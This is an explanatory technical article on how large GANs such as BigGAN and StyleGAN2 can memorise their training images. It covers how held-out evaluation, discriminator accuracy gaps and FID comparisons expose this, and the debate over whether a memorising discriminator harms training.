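# Overfitting in Large GANs: Memorisation of the Training Set and How Held-Out Evaluation Exposes It

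## How GANs are trained and scored, and three ways they can overfit

A generative adversarial network (GAN) learns to produce new images that resemble those in a collection. It consists of two neural networks, which are functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The *generator* turns a list of random numbers into an image. The *discriminator* takes an image and returns a score for how likely it is to be real rather than generated. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method, and for some years GANs led the field in realistic image generation. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (April 2026) no longer counts them as the frontier approach, though industry still uses them where an image has to be generated in a single step.

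Every GAN learns from a finite set of images. CIFAR-10, a standard small dataset, has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) used it to train BigGAN, the best-known large GAN, in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. A large enough network can memorise its training set, meaning that it comes to depend on those particular images and not only on what they have in common. In a GAN, either the generator or the discriminator can do this, and the usual scores may not detect it. *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (Shateri, Messina and colleagues, 2023) notes that there is no generally accepted notion of overfitting for generative models.

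### Training one network against another

The generator's input is the *latent vector* $z$, a list of random numbers. In a typical setup it holds 128 numbers, each from a standard normal distribution. The generator itself contains no chance: the same $z$ always gives the same image $G(z)$, and a fresh $z$ gives a fresh image. Goodfellow and colleagues set the two networks against each other in one formula:

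$$\min_G \max_D \; V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real image, $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of real images, and $p_z$ is the distribution of latent vectors. $D(x)$ is the probability the discriminator assigns to $x$ being real, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many draws. The discriminator is trained to maximise $V$ by scoring real images near 1 and generated ones near 0. The generator is trained to minimise $V$, and it can affect only the right-hand term.

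In practice, the discriminator and generator take turns. The training program draws a small batch of latent vectors and a batch of real images, and adjusts the discriminator's weights slightly to raise $V$. It may repeat this a few times. Then it draws new latent vectors and adjusts the generator's weights slightly to lower $V$. BigGAN uses two discriminator steps per generator step, while Goodfellow and colleagues used one when they introduced GANs. They did not train the discriminator to completion at every turn because that would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, the discriminator would overfit.

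The generator's half of this loop contains no $x$, so no real image ever enters the generator. Instead, the generator receives the discriminator's gradient, which indicates how much to brighten or darken each pixel of a generated picture to raise its score. Training passes this gradient back through the generator's weights. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this might be a statistical advantage, since training doesn't copy pieces of the training images directly into those weights. The generator can still learn to copy indirectly, because a discriminator that gives high scores only near particular training images will have gradients that point towards those images.

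Most large GANs use a variant of the objective, the *hinge loss*. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) tested it on CIFAR-10, crediting it to earlier work, and got better results than with the original formula; BigGAN uses it too. Written as two quantities to minimise, it is

$$L_D = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\max(0,\, 1 - D(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\max(0,\, 1 + D(G(z)))]$$

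$$L_G = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[D(G(z))]$$

where $L_D$ is the discriminator's loss and $L_G$ the generator's. $D$ is no longer a probability and can be any number, positive or negative. A real image adds to $L_D$ only while its score is below 1, and a generated image only while its score is above −1. Once every real image in the training set is past the one mark and every generated image past the other, $L_D$ is zero. A discriminator can reach zero by finding some general difference between photographs and imitations. On a finite training set it can also get there by recognising the training images one by one, and the loss is the same in both cases.

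### The images and the distribution behind them

Both formulas average over $p_{\text{data}}$, the *true distribution*, which covers all the images the source could have supplied, each weighted by its probability. Natural images are usually assumed to number on the order of $10^{50}$, a figure Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020) mention in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*. Researchers have no access to the true distribution. They have only a sample, which defines the *empirical distribution* $\hat p_{\text{train}}$. For CIFAR-10, $\hat p_{\text{train}}$ assigns a probability of 1/50,000 to each training image and zero to every other image.

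To find out whether a network has learned about the source or only about the sample, researchers keep some images back. The networks learn from the *training set*. Researchers use a *validation set* to make decisions along the way, such as when to stop or which settings to prefer, and a *test set* for the final measurement, after all the decisions. The validation and test sets are both *held-out sets*, meaning real images from the same source that are not used to adjust the weights. They can stand in for the true distribution only if they do not overlap with the training set. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) includes this condition in its definition of the problem.

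A hypothetical generator that stores the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and returns one at random illustrates the difference. Its latent vector is a single integer from 1 to 50,000, and its output distribution is exactly $\hat p_{\text{train}}$. Gulrajani and colleagues use this memoriser as the baseline that any useful model should beat.

It is also, awkwardly, the perfect solution to the training problem. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, for a fixed generator with output distribution $p_g$, the best possible discriminator is

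$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

and that with this discriminator $V$ reaches its lowest value, $-\log 4$, only when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$. At that point $D^*$ is ½ everywhere and the discriminator can do no better than a coin toss. But real training replaces the average over $p_{\text{data}}$ with an average over the training set. Put $\hat p_{\text{train}}$ into the theorem in place of $p_{\text{data}}$, and the unique optimum is $p_g = \hat p_{\text{train}}$, which is the memoriser. Shateri and colleagues state the result in this form. So if a trained GAN does something more interesting than replay its training set, the reason lies outside the objective. It could be that the networks can express only a limited family of distributions, or that the alternating steps never reach the optimum. The theorem assumes unlimited capacity and a fully optimised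 discriminator, and real GANs have neither.

### Two scores

A GAN generates samples but provides no formula for the probability of a given image, so researchers cannot test it as they usually test a statistical model, by computing the probability it gives to held-out data. Instead, they judge its samples. The two standard scores both use Inception, an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, proposed the *Inception Score* (IS):

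$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_g}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid x) \,\|\, p(y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is a generated image, $y$ is one of the classifier's 1,000 labels, $p(y \mid x)$ is the list of probabilities the classifier gives those labels for that image, and $p(y)$ is the average of these lists over all generated images. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one list of probabilities is from another. The score is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the labels vary widely across images. Barratt and Sharma (2018), in *A Note on the Inception Score*, showed that the score lies between 1 and 1,000. It is 1 if every image gets the same list of probabilities. It is 10 if the classifier assigns each image to one of ten labels with full confidence and each label gets an equal share of the images.

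The Inception Score is usually calculated by splitting 50,000 generated images into ten groups of 5,000 and averaging the groups' scores, without comparing them with real images. A generator that has memorised the CIFAR-10 training set therefore gets the same score as the training images, which Barratt and Sharma measured at about 11.2. The score can exceed 10, the number of CIFAR-10 classes, because the classifier uses ImageNet's labels, which include moving vans and fox squirrels. Barratt and Sharma noted that a generator replaying well-chosen training images would score extremely well, and asked researchers to also report other evidence that a model has not overfitted.

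Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, objected to precisely this absence of real images and introduced the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID). The procedure takes the numbers in one of Inception's last layers as a description of an image, its features. It computes the mean and the covariance matrix of these features for a set of real images and for a set of generated ones, and then the distance between two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with those means and covariances:

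$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert m - m_w \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $m$ and $C$ are the mean and covariance of the features of generated images, $m_w$ and $C_w$ are those of real ("real-world") images, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term measures the difference between the average features, and the second measures the difference in how the features spread and vary together. A lower score is better, and zero means the means and covariances are equal.

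The score then depends on which real images are used to compute $m_w$ and $C_w$. Heusel and colleagues compared 50,000 generated images with the whole training set. They also stopped training when FID no longer fell, so they used the same images to train the network, choose the stopping point and compute the final score. This practice has continued beyond GANs. *Improved Distributional Diffusion Models* (2026), on a newer family of image generators, compares 50,000 samples with the full ImageNet training set. *Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) uses all 202,599 images of the face collection CelebA, and the training splits of two other face collections, with 25,000 and 60,000 images. Scoring against the training set is standard in image generation, although reporting training-set accuracy for a classifier would be a beginner's mistake. This protocol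 makes a generator that memorises the training set almost impossible to beat, because its samples differ from the reference images only through random sampling.

### Three things people call overfitting

**The discriminator treats training images and held-out images differently.** Shateri and colleagues write this *generalisation gap* as

$$g = \mathbb{E}[\phi(D(x_{\text{train}}))] - \mathbb{E}[\phi(D(x_{\text{test}}))]$$

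the average score on training images minus the average on test images, with $\phi$ either the logarithm or nothing at all. They followed a GAN as it trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. In the early rounds the discriminator gave high scores to training and test digits alike and low scores to generated ones. By round 100 it gave much the same scores to all three. Several hundred rounds later it gave high scores to the training digits alone, and test digits scored like generated ones. The generated digits looked realistic by then, so the gap did not come with visibly bad samples. It does have a cost in privacy: someone with access to such a discriminator can use its scores to work out which images it trained on, in some published cases with 100% accuracy.

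This test is not useful for the memoriser, which has no discriminator. If someone trained one against it on the same 50,000 images, the real and generated images would be identical, so the best possible output would be ½ on each. The objective would not constrain the output on held-out images, because they are in neither set. A network that returned ½ for every picture would therefore be optimal and have a gap of zero, even though the generator only copies. A discriminator could conceivably also have a gap when its generator copies nothing. BigGAN's discriminator was right on more than 98% of training images and only 50–55% of validation images, but that alone doesn't show whether the generator copied anything.

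**The generator copies.** Its outputs are near-duplicates of training images. One common measure compares distances to the nearest training image:

$$m_G = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{x \in \text{train}} d(x_{\text{test}}, x)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{x \in \text{train}} d(G(z), x)\big]}$$

where $d$ is some distance between two images, for instance the ordinary Euclidean distance between their pixel values. The top is how far a typical held-out image lies from its closest training image, and the bottom is the same for a typical generated image. If the ratio is above 1, generated images sit closer to the training set than fresh real images do, and Shateri and colleagues read that as memorisation. The memoriser's distance is always zero, so its ratio is infinite. This is the one sense of the word in which the toy case is beyond argument. Trained generators are harder to judge, partly because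 the ratio is an average: a generator that copied one time in a hundred would hardly move it.

**The score is better against training images than against held-out ones.** The gap can be measured by computing FID once with each set as the reference and taking the difference. For the memoriser on CIFAR-10, Gulrajani and colleagues got 0.51 against the training set and 5.63 against the test set. However, FID runs too high on small samples. Borji (2021), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, says it usually needs more than 50,000 images, and CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images. Part of the gap can therefore come from the size of the reference set, so a fair test uses the same number of training and test images as references. The Inception Score cannot show this gap because its formula doesn't use a reference set.

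### A gap is not yet overfitting

All three of these are observations at one moment, and a difference at one moment is weaker evidence of overfitting than it seems. In *Investigating Under and Overfitting in Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, Adlam, Weill and Kapoor (2019) distinguish overfitting from the generalisation gap. The generalisation gap is the value of a measure on the true distribution minus its value on the training set. Overfitting is a change in which the measure improves on the training set at the expense of its value on the true distribution.

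A generator overfits if its samples get closer to the training images while its whole distribution gets further from the true one. A discriminator overfits if it gets better at separating the training images from generated samples but worse at separating the true distribution from the generator's. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a generator's FID against the training set falls from 10 to 8. If its held-out FID falls from 12 to 11 over the same period, the generator is not overfitting, even though the gap between the two scores has widened from 2 to 3. If the held-out FID rises from 12 to 13, the generator is overfitting.

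This distinction determined how Adlam and colleagues interpreted their experiment. They trained GANs on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images with discriminators of increasing width, from 8 to 256 channels per layer. Wider discriminators tended to have a larger gap between their values on training and test images. On test images, the value kept fluctuating around zero, as it would for a discriminator scoring at random. Since it never got worse, they reported no overfitting, which was correct by their definition. But that definition is lenient here, because a discriminator that was never better than chance on held-out images had no held-out performance to lose. Perhaps more strikingly, the generators improved while learning from these discriminators, which they found puzzling.

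The memoriser has no training history, but it can be compared with an ordinary GAN. Gulrajani and colleagues measured a test-set FID of 38.6 for their GAN and 5.63 for the memoriser. Replacing the GAN with the memoriser opens a gap between training and test FID, but both scores improve, so by FID the switch does not count as overfitting. They also used a *neural network divergence*, which trains a new network to tell generated images from real ones and uses its success as the distance between the two sets. By that measure the memoriser is almost perfect on the training set but worse than the GAN on the test set, 14.7 against 12.9 (lower is better), so the switch is overfitting in the strict sense. The definition is sound, but whether it classes the same switch as overfitting depends on the measure used.

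Researchers disagree about overfitting in large GANs. Brock and colleagues hold that BigGAN's discriminator does memorise the training set, and that this fits its role of distilling the data into a useful signal for the generator. By contrast, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, hold that discriminator overfitting typically makes training diverge when data are scarce. Gulrajani and colleagues criticise the scores used to evaluate GANs, because storing the training set beats the best models in the field on many of them.

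## The view that a memorising discriminator is doing its job

The best case for tolerating a memorising discriminator comes from work on scaling up GANs. In 2018 the leading GAN for ImageNet was SA-GAN, which trained on batches of 256 images and reached an IS of 52.5 and an FID of 18.65. Brock and colleagues enlarged it step by step. Increasing the batch size to 2,048 raised the IS to about 77, and widening every layer by half raised it to 93. They then changed how the class label and the latent vector enter the generator. The resulting model, BigGAN, had 158 million weights, 88 million of them in the discriminator, and reached an IS of 99 and an FID of 8.5 on images of 128 by 128 pixels.

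No earlier GAN had come close to those scores on ImageNet. Yet the discriminator behind them did badly on photographs outside its training set.

### Bigger models that collapsed

SA-GAN at its original size ran for a million iterations without collapsing. With batches of 2,048 it collapsed after 732,000 iterations, the wider version after 295,000, and BigGAN after about 165,000, averaged over eight random starts. During collapse, the samples go from the best of the run to the worst within a few hundred iterations, so Brock and colleagues reported scores from weights saved just before it happened.

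They also looked for the cause of the collapse, starting with the weights. The largest singular value of a layer's weight matrix is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. In a few of the generator's layers, usually including the first, this value grew throughout training and exploded at collapse. Clamping it stopped the explosion, but training collapsed anyway. The discriminator's singular values spiked repeatedly during training and jumped only a little at collapse. Its loss fell towards zero during training, then shot up at collapse.

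A hinge loss near zero does not show whether the discriminator has memorised its training images, so Brock and colleagues ran discriminators from before collapse on ImageNet's training set and its 50,000 validation images. Whatever regularisation they had used, the discriminators classified more than 98% of training images as real, which for the hinge loss means a score above zero, but between 50% and 55% of validation images.

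"Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis", the paper that introduced BigGAN, concluded that the discriminator was memorising the training set. It judged this to be in line with the discriminator's role, which is "to distill the training data and provide a useful learning signal" for the generator. That judgement is an interpretation, not a measurement, but there is a reasonable argument for it. The generator learns only from the discriminator's gradient at the generator's own samples, which are always new, and never uses the discriminator's output on held-out photographs. BigGAN's discriminator takes two steps per iteration, so over 165,000 iterations it processes about 676 million real images, which means it sees each of the 1.28 million training photographs more than 500 times. It processes about as many generated images, but practically never the same one twice.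 It can therefore memorise the real images but not the generated ones, which are where the generator gets its gradient.

### Why half, and not none?

The validation result is odd if "memorising" is meant literally. Three simple accounts of what the discriminator has learned lead to very different predictions for the 50,000 validation images.

| If the discriminator is | Validation images scored as real |
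|---|---|
| a lookup table of training photographs | close to 0 |
| a general judge of realism | about 49,000 (98%, as in training) |
| arbitrary on anything it did not train on | no fixed number; about 25,000 if its scores fall evenly around zero |
| Observed | 25,000 to 27,500 |

Arbitrary behaviour fits the result best, though less closely than it appears to. Every validation image is real, so the validation accuracy measures only how often the discriminator classifies real images as real. A network that classified every image as real would score 100%. Brock and colleagues called the result no better than random guessing, but that would be right only if the test had equal numbers of real and generated images.

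Comparison with generated images is more informative. Brock and colleagues don't report what share of these score above zero, but the loss limits it. A generated image that scores above zero has a hinge loss above 1, so if the average loss on generated images were 0.1, fewer than one in ten could score above zero. A discriminator with a loss near zero therefore rejects nearly all fresh generated images, while accepting about half of the unseen photographs. It can still tell the two apart to a fair degree, though much less well than on its training set.

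Random guessing on 50,000 images would rarely move the share classified as real more than half a percentage point from 50%, so chance does not explain a share of 55%. At least some of these discriminators classified slightly more than half of the unseen photographs as real.

The figure is not near zero because GAN training never teaches the discriminator to treat everything outside the training set as fake, as a lookup table would. The discriminator never gets a real photograph labelled as generated. *Déjà Vu* (2018), a study of memorisation in image networks, did teach its networks such a default by training them to separate a stored set of images from a large pool of other images, rather than from a generator's output. It also notes that in earlier experiments, where networks fitted random labels, the output for unseen images was undefined. BigGAN's discriminator is closer to that situation.

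A photograph at this resolution consists of 49,152 numbers, and the discriminator has about 69 weights per training photograph. Those weights are far too few to store the images, but they could be enough to tell them apart by a small set of traits. An unseen photograph may share enough of these traits for the discriminator to classify it as real.

People discussing the BigGAN result on forums have offered further explanations, all of them conjecture. One is that the discriminator's output is meaningless away from the training photographs and the generated images, and that these meaningless outputs split about evenly between real and fake. Another is that the discriminator gives high scores in a fuzzy region around each training photograph, and that these regions shrink as training goes on. The second conjecture can be tested, because it implies that the share of validation images scored as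 real should start high and fall.

Brock and colleagues reported a single percentage for validation accuracy, which cannot show whether the discriminator's output on those images was arbitrary or whether it had learned a general notion of realism for some kinds of image and memorised the rest. Both cases can give 50%, but the spread of the validation scores would help tell them apart. Arbitrary output should give scores clustered somewhere around zero, while partial generalisation should give one group of high scores and another of low ones.

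### Later repeats of the test

The closest repeat came a year later, when Kavalerov, Czaja and Chellappa (2019), in *A Multi-Class Hinge Loss for Conditional GANs*, trained SA-GAN on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels with batches of 1,024, alongside a variant that also learns to classify each image. Throughout training, they tracked the share of validation images that the discriminator scored above zero. This share was so noisy that they plotted its average over 100,000 iterations, which declined to around 50%. On training images, the share held steady at 98% for SA-GAN and 91% for the variant.

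The shrinking-regions conjecture predicts this decline, but so do other explanations. The decline also makes the fifty per cent figure less mysterious, since it may only be the value that a falling, fluctuating curve had reached when the researchers measured it.

In the variant, Kavalerov and colleagues added one layer on top of the discriminator's last features to predict which of ImageNet's 1,000 classes an image belongs to. On validation photographs this layer was right about half the time, and its accuracy held steady or slipped only slightly while the real-or-generated result got worse. The two 50% figures mean different things because guessing would be right half the time on real against generated, but only one time in a thousand on the classes. The discriminator's features still carried over to new photographs well enough to identify their contents, so the memorisation showed up in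 its judgement of real against generated rather than across the network as a whole.

With less data, the held-out accuracy drops below 50%. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training*, trained BigGAN on CIFAR-10. Even with the full training set, the gap between the discriminator's training and validation accuracy kept widening. With 10% or 20% of the images, training accuracy quickly approached 100% and validation accuracy fell below 30%, closer to what a lookup table would give. *Stop Throwing Away Discriminators! Re-using Adversaries for Test-Time Training* (2021) describes a more extreme case, in which a discriminator trained with a different loss, least squares, memorised its real examples and classified held-out real ones as fake, while still recognising the generated ones correctly. An explanation of BigGAN's 50% figure should therefore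 also explain why smaller datasets lower it.

Published repeats of the held-out accuracy test are hard to find for GANs at least as large as BigGAN. In *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025) trained a GAN with 602 million weights on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Their main experiments cover image quality, variety and the amount of training needed, but not the discriminator's accuracy on held-out photographs.

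### From memorising to spikes

Brock and colleagues defended memorisation but also suspected that it might destabilise training. Their proposed mechanism starts from the hinge loss, which gives the discriminator no gradient for real images scored above 1 or generated images scored below −1. The original GAN loss behaves in nearly the same way, since its gradient approaches zero as the discriminator becomes confident and correct.

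A simplified version makes the effect visible. Suppose the discriminator adds one constant, $b$, to every score. Under plain gradient descent, a single training step changes that constant by

$$\Delta b = \eta\,(r - f)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate (the size of the steps), $r$ is the share of real images in the batch that score below 1, and $f$ is the share of generated images that score above −1. Early in training both shares are large and roughly cancel. Once the discriminator has memorised the photographs, $r$ is zero. But $f$ stays above zero, because the generator keeps changing and some of its new samples land above the mark. So $b$ falls a little at every step, and the scores of the real images fall with it. Eventually many photographs drop below 1 together, $r$ jumps, and the discriminator gets a strong push back towards "real".

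Brock and colleagues thought this could account for the spikes in the discriminator's singular values, which rise sharply and then decline slowly with some oscillation. A drifting constant would also move the scores of held-out photographs up and down, which might be why Kavalerov and colleagues found their validation curve so noisy. Kang and Park (2020), in *ContraGAN*, trained BigGAN's architecture on Tiny ImageNet, which has 500 training images in each of 200 classes. The gap between training and validation accuracy passed 50 percentage points before training collapsed, and a rise in validation accuracy could then signal the collapse. A strong push towards "real" would also produce such a rise. Neither Kavalerov's group nor Kang and Park set out to test the mechanism, however.

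Brock and colleagues tested this by removing or shrinking the flat part of the loss. They first tried the Wasserstein loss, which has no flat part, so every image always contributes a gradient. Their models did not train stably with it for more than a few thousand iterations. They then widened the hinge loss's margin, the score beyond which an image stops contributing a gradient. A network could normally cancel this change by scaling up all its scores, but BigGAN uses spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the output can change with the input, so the margin has a real effect.

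Widening the margin up to threefold did not prevent collapse or reduce the spikes. Still wider margins made training as unstable as it was with the Wasserstein loss, and halving the margin made the images worse. These results count against the mechanism, but not decisively, because a discriminator that can score 98% of its training photographs beyond one margin may learn to score them beyond a wider one.

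### The price of stability

Brock and colleagues could stop the collapse, but only by accepting worse images. Their main tool was the R1 penalty, an extra term in the discriminator's loss:

$$R_1 = \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\lVert \nabla D(x) \rVert^2\big]$$

Here $\nabla D(x)$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels of a real image $x$, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. It is large when small changes to a real image change its score a lot, so one might expect it to discourage sharp peaks in the score around individual training images.

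At the usual penalty strength of 10, training did not collapse, but the IS fell by 45%, to a maximum of 55. At strength 1, the weakest setting in that experiment without a sudden collapse, the IS fell by 20%. Performance worsened as the penalty grew across the nine strengths tested, from 0.001 to 10.

Dropout, which randomly switches off part of a layer during training, had the same effect. Applied to the discriminator's last feature layer with 80% of the units kept, it prevented collapse but limited the IS to 70. Two other penalties on the discriminator's weights had similar effects. If memorisation was the trouble, a smaller discriminator should have helped, because it has less capacity to memorise, but it made training worse. Brock and colleagues concluded that it was better to leave the discriminator fairly free, let training collapse late, and keep the weights from before the collapse.

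The validation figure stayed at 50–55% regardless of the regularisation, so the penalties stabilised training without making the discriminator generalise. Runs that never collapsed memorised as well, which is good evidence for the tolerant view's claim that memorisation alone is not enough to cause collapse. But the same result undercuts another part of that view, because the 45% loss in IS cannot come from preventing memorisation if the penalty did not prevent it. Brock and colleagues never had a large discriminator that generalised, so they could not compare images from a model trained with one to BigGAN's.

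Their intervention experiments give firmer support. They took weights from 10,000 or 20,000 iterations before a known collapse, changed one thing, and resumed training. When they froze the generator, the discriminator stayed stable and its loss fell slowly towards zero. When they froze the discriminator, the generator's output collapsed at once and the discriminator's loss rose above 300, compared with a normal range of 0 to 3. Reducing only the discriminator's learning rate also caused immediate collapse. Reducing only the generator's learning rate could delay collapse, in some cases by more than 100,000 iterations, but the images stopped improving or slowly got worse.

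A GAN at this scale evidently needs a discriminator that stays ahead of its generator, and anything that slows the discriminator down could let the generator catch up. This is the most convincing reason not to worry too much about the discriminator's performance on held-out photographs. Keeping the discriminator ahead isn't enough for stability, though, since giving it extra steps either had no effect or delayed collapse while severely impairing training.

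The result on smaller discriminators does not hold when data are scarce. When Zhao and colleagues trained BigGAN on a tenth of CIFAR-10, cutting both networks to a quarter of their channels lowered the FID from 39.8 to about 29, although augmenting the images worked better still. The benefit of extra capacity outweighed the harm from memorisation with 1.28 million photographs, but the harm was greater with 5,000.

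Large GANs can also now be trained stably with less loss of quality than in 2018. The GAN that Hyun and colleagues built uses penalties closely related to R1 on both real and generated images. It trained reliably at four sizes and reached an FID of 2.18 after 60 passes through ImageNet, against 6.95 for BigGAN in their comparison. The penalties are not the only change, since the network works on compressed images and its discriminator also learns to match the features of a pretrained vision model. Still, large GANs do not have to lose as much quality as BigGAN did to train stably.

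They also found that enlarging only the discriminator improved the images more than enlarging only the generator, which is consistent with the idea that the discriminator's job is to supply a good signal. One of their models diverged when they reused the learning rate of a smaller one, and they fixed this by lowering the rate in proportion to the network's width. Some instability at scale therefore comes from step sizes and can be explained without memorisation.

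### The generator, and a dataset 200 times larger

If the discriminator has memorised its training photographs, its gradient might lead the generator to reproduce them. Brock and colleagues checked for this by searching the training images of the same class for the nearest neighbours of generated samples, measuring distance in pixels, VGG-16 features and ResNet-50 features. The neighbours were visibly different from the samples. The researchers also moved gradually from one latent vector and class to another, and the generated pictures changed smoothly, whereas a generator that only stored photographs might be expected to jump between them. They concluded that the model does not simply memorise training data. A handful of neighbour pictures is weak evidence because it could easily miss occasional copies, but it does rule out a generator that mostly replays its training set.

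In their last experiment, they trained BigGAN at 256 by 256 pixels on 292 million images from JFT-300M, a labelled collection more than 200 times the size of ImageNet. Training stayed stable for many hundreds of thousands of iterations without the heavy regularisation that ImageNet had required. Doubling the base width from 64 to 128 channels cut the FID from 23.5 to 13.8, as measured with a classifier trained on JFT, while that much extra capacity had brought no benefit on ImageNet.

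Individual photographs in JFT would have been far harder to memorise. In half a million iterations the discriminator would process each one about seven times, against more than 500 times for BigGAN on ImageNet. The largest JFT model had 356 million weights across its two networks, little more than one per photograph. Its stability is therefore some evidence against the tolerant view, because we would expect it if memorisation contributed to the collapses on ImageNet. Brock and colleagues concluded only that larger datasets may partly relieve instability.

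Another possible reason is that JFT's images are more varied and often contain several objects, which may have made them harder for the generator to imitate and made it easier for the discriminator to stay ahead. The train-and-validation test would have helped to choose between these explanations, but Brock and colleagues did not report it for the JFT models. If those discriminators had scored held-out photographs almost as highly as training ones, memorisation would be a likely cause of the ImageNet collapses. If they had shown the same gap as on ImageNet and still trained stably, the case that memorisation is harmless would be much stronger.

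## The view that discriminator overfitting is what ruins training

The BigGAN run on JFT-300M changed both the number and the variety of photographs, so its stability could have come from either. Karras and colleagues avoided this problem by training the same GAN on smaller and smaller subsets of one image collection and recording when training went wrong. They concluded that with too few images the discriminator overfits, its feedback to the generator becomes meaningless, and training diverges.

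### Shrinking one dataset

Karras and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of 70,000 photographs of faces, at 256 by 256 pixels. They had also tried BigGAN, but about half of those runs failed to converge, whereas StyleGAN2 runs reached nearly the same FID each time. Each run used its own random subset of faces and its own starting weights. The researchers doubled the largest set to 140,000 images by adding a mirror image of every face. Training lasted until the discriminator had processed 25 million real images, which is about 5,000 passes over a set of 5,000 faces and fewer than 180 over the set of 140,000.

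*Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* computes FID between 50,000 generated faces and all the available real ones, regardless of which subset the GAN was trained on. For a GAN trained on 5,000 faces, 93% of the reference images were faces that neither network had trained on, so the score is close to a held-out test. For a GAN trained on the full set, it is the usual score against the training images.

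In every run, FID fell at first, then stopped improving and started to rise. This happened earlier when there were fewer faces in the training set. The table gives the median FID of three runs. The last column is for adaptive augmentation (ADA), the remedy they proposed.

| Training faces | StyleGAN2 | StyleGAN2 with ADA |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100.16 | 21.29 |
| 5,000 | 49.68 | 10.96 |
| 10,000 | 30.74 | 8.13 |
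| 30,000 | 12.31 | 5.46 |
| 70,000 | 5.28 | 4.30 |
| 140,000 (with mirror images) | 3.71 | 3.81 |

A second collection, photographs of cats from a dataset called LSUN, gave the same pattern, from 186.91 with 1,000 cats to 7.98 with 200,000.

Part of any such rise in FID could be an artefact, because FID is biased when a set is small. To estimate the bias, Karras and colleagues simulated a generator that replays its training subset exactly. The bias was negligible from 20,000 faces upwards and dominated the score at 2,000 and below. With 1,000 faces, the replaying generator scored about the same as ADA. Plain StyleGAN2 scored nearly five times worse than the replaying generator, and bias cannot explain that gap. ADA's score is limited evidence of quality, because at this size FID cannot distinguish a good model from one that copies its training set.

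### What the discriminator was doing meanwhile

StyleGAN2 uses the original GAN loss, with a discriminator that outputs a raw score instead of a probability and classifies an image as real if the score is above zero. During training, the researchers recorded scores for training faces, generated faces and a validation set of real faces. The scores for training and generated faces overlapped at first but later drifted apart, and FID began to rise at about the point where too little overlap remained. The validation faces increasingly scored like generated ones, and the discriminator's accuracy on them dropped.

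The discriminator kept getting better at separating its training faces from generated ones while getting worse on other faces from the same source, which is overfitting in the strict sense that Adlam and colleagues proposed.

Still, the best argument for the tolerant view is that the generator never uses the discriminator's score on a validation face, so any damage has to come through the gradient at generated images. Karras and colleagues examined this gradient in GANs trained on 10,000 faces. Without augmentation, it became very simple over time and depended on only a handful of features, which left the generator free to make images that were otherwise nonsensical. With augmentation, it stayed detailed. Their evidence is a set of example pictures of the gradient, which illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how much of the rise in FID it explains.

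Starting from a GAN already trained on another face collection did not prevent the problem either. FID reached a reasonable level quickly and then got worse again. Freezing some of the discriminator's layers, a known technique for this situation, helped a little but did not stop FID from worsening.

### Two measures of overfitting

From these observations they built two measures:

$$r_v = \frac{\bar D_{\text{train}} - \bar D_{\text{val}}}{\bar D_{\text{train}} - \bar D_{\text{gen}}} \qquad\qquad r_t = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{train}}\big[\operatorname{sign} D(x)\big]$$

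Here $D(x)$ is the discriminator's raw score for an image $x$, and $\bar D$ is its mean over training, validation or generated images. Each average covers four successive batches of 64 images. For both measures, 0 means no overfitting and 1 means complete overfitting.

The measure $r_v$ locates the validation images on a line between the generated images and the training images. Suppose the mean score is 2.0 on training images, 0.5 on validation images and −1.0 on generated ones. Then

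$$r_v = \frac{2.0 - 0.5}{2.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{1.5}{3.0} = 0.5$$

so the discriminator scores unseen real images exactly halfway between the images it trained on and the fakes. Had the validation mean been 2.0, $r_v$ would be 0, and had it been −1.0, $r_v$ would be 1.

The measure $r_t$ is the average sign of the discriminator's scores on training images, counting +1 for a positive score and −1 for a negative one. If 80% of training images score above zero, $r_t$ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This can work without held-out images because, with StyleGAN2's loss, the scores of real and generated images move apart symmetrically around zero as overfitting gets worse, so the training scores alone indicate how far the two groups have separated. This is useful for small datasets of, say, 2,000 images, where setting any aside would leave too few for training.

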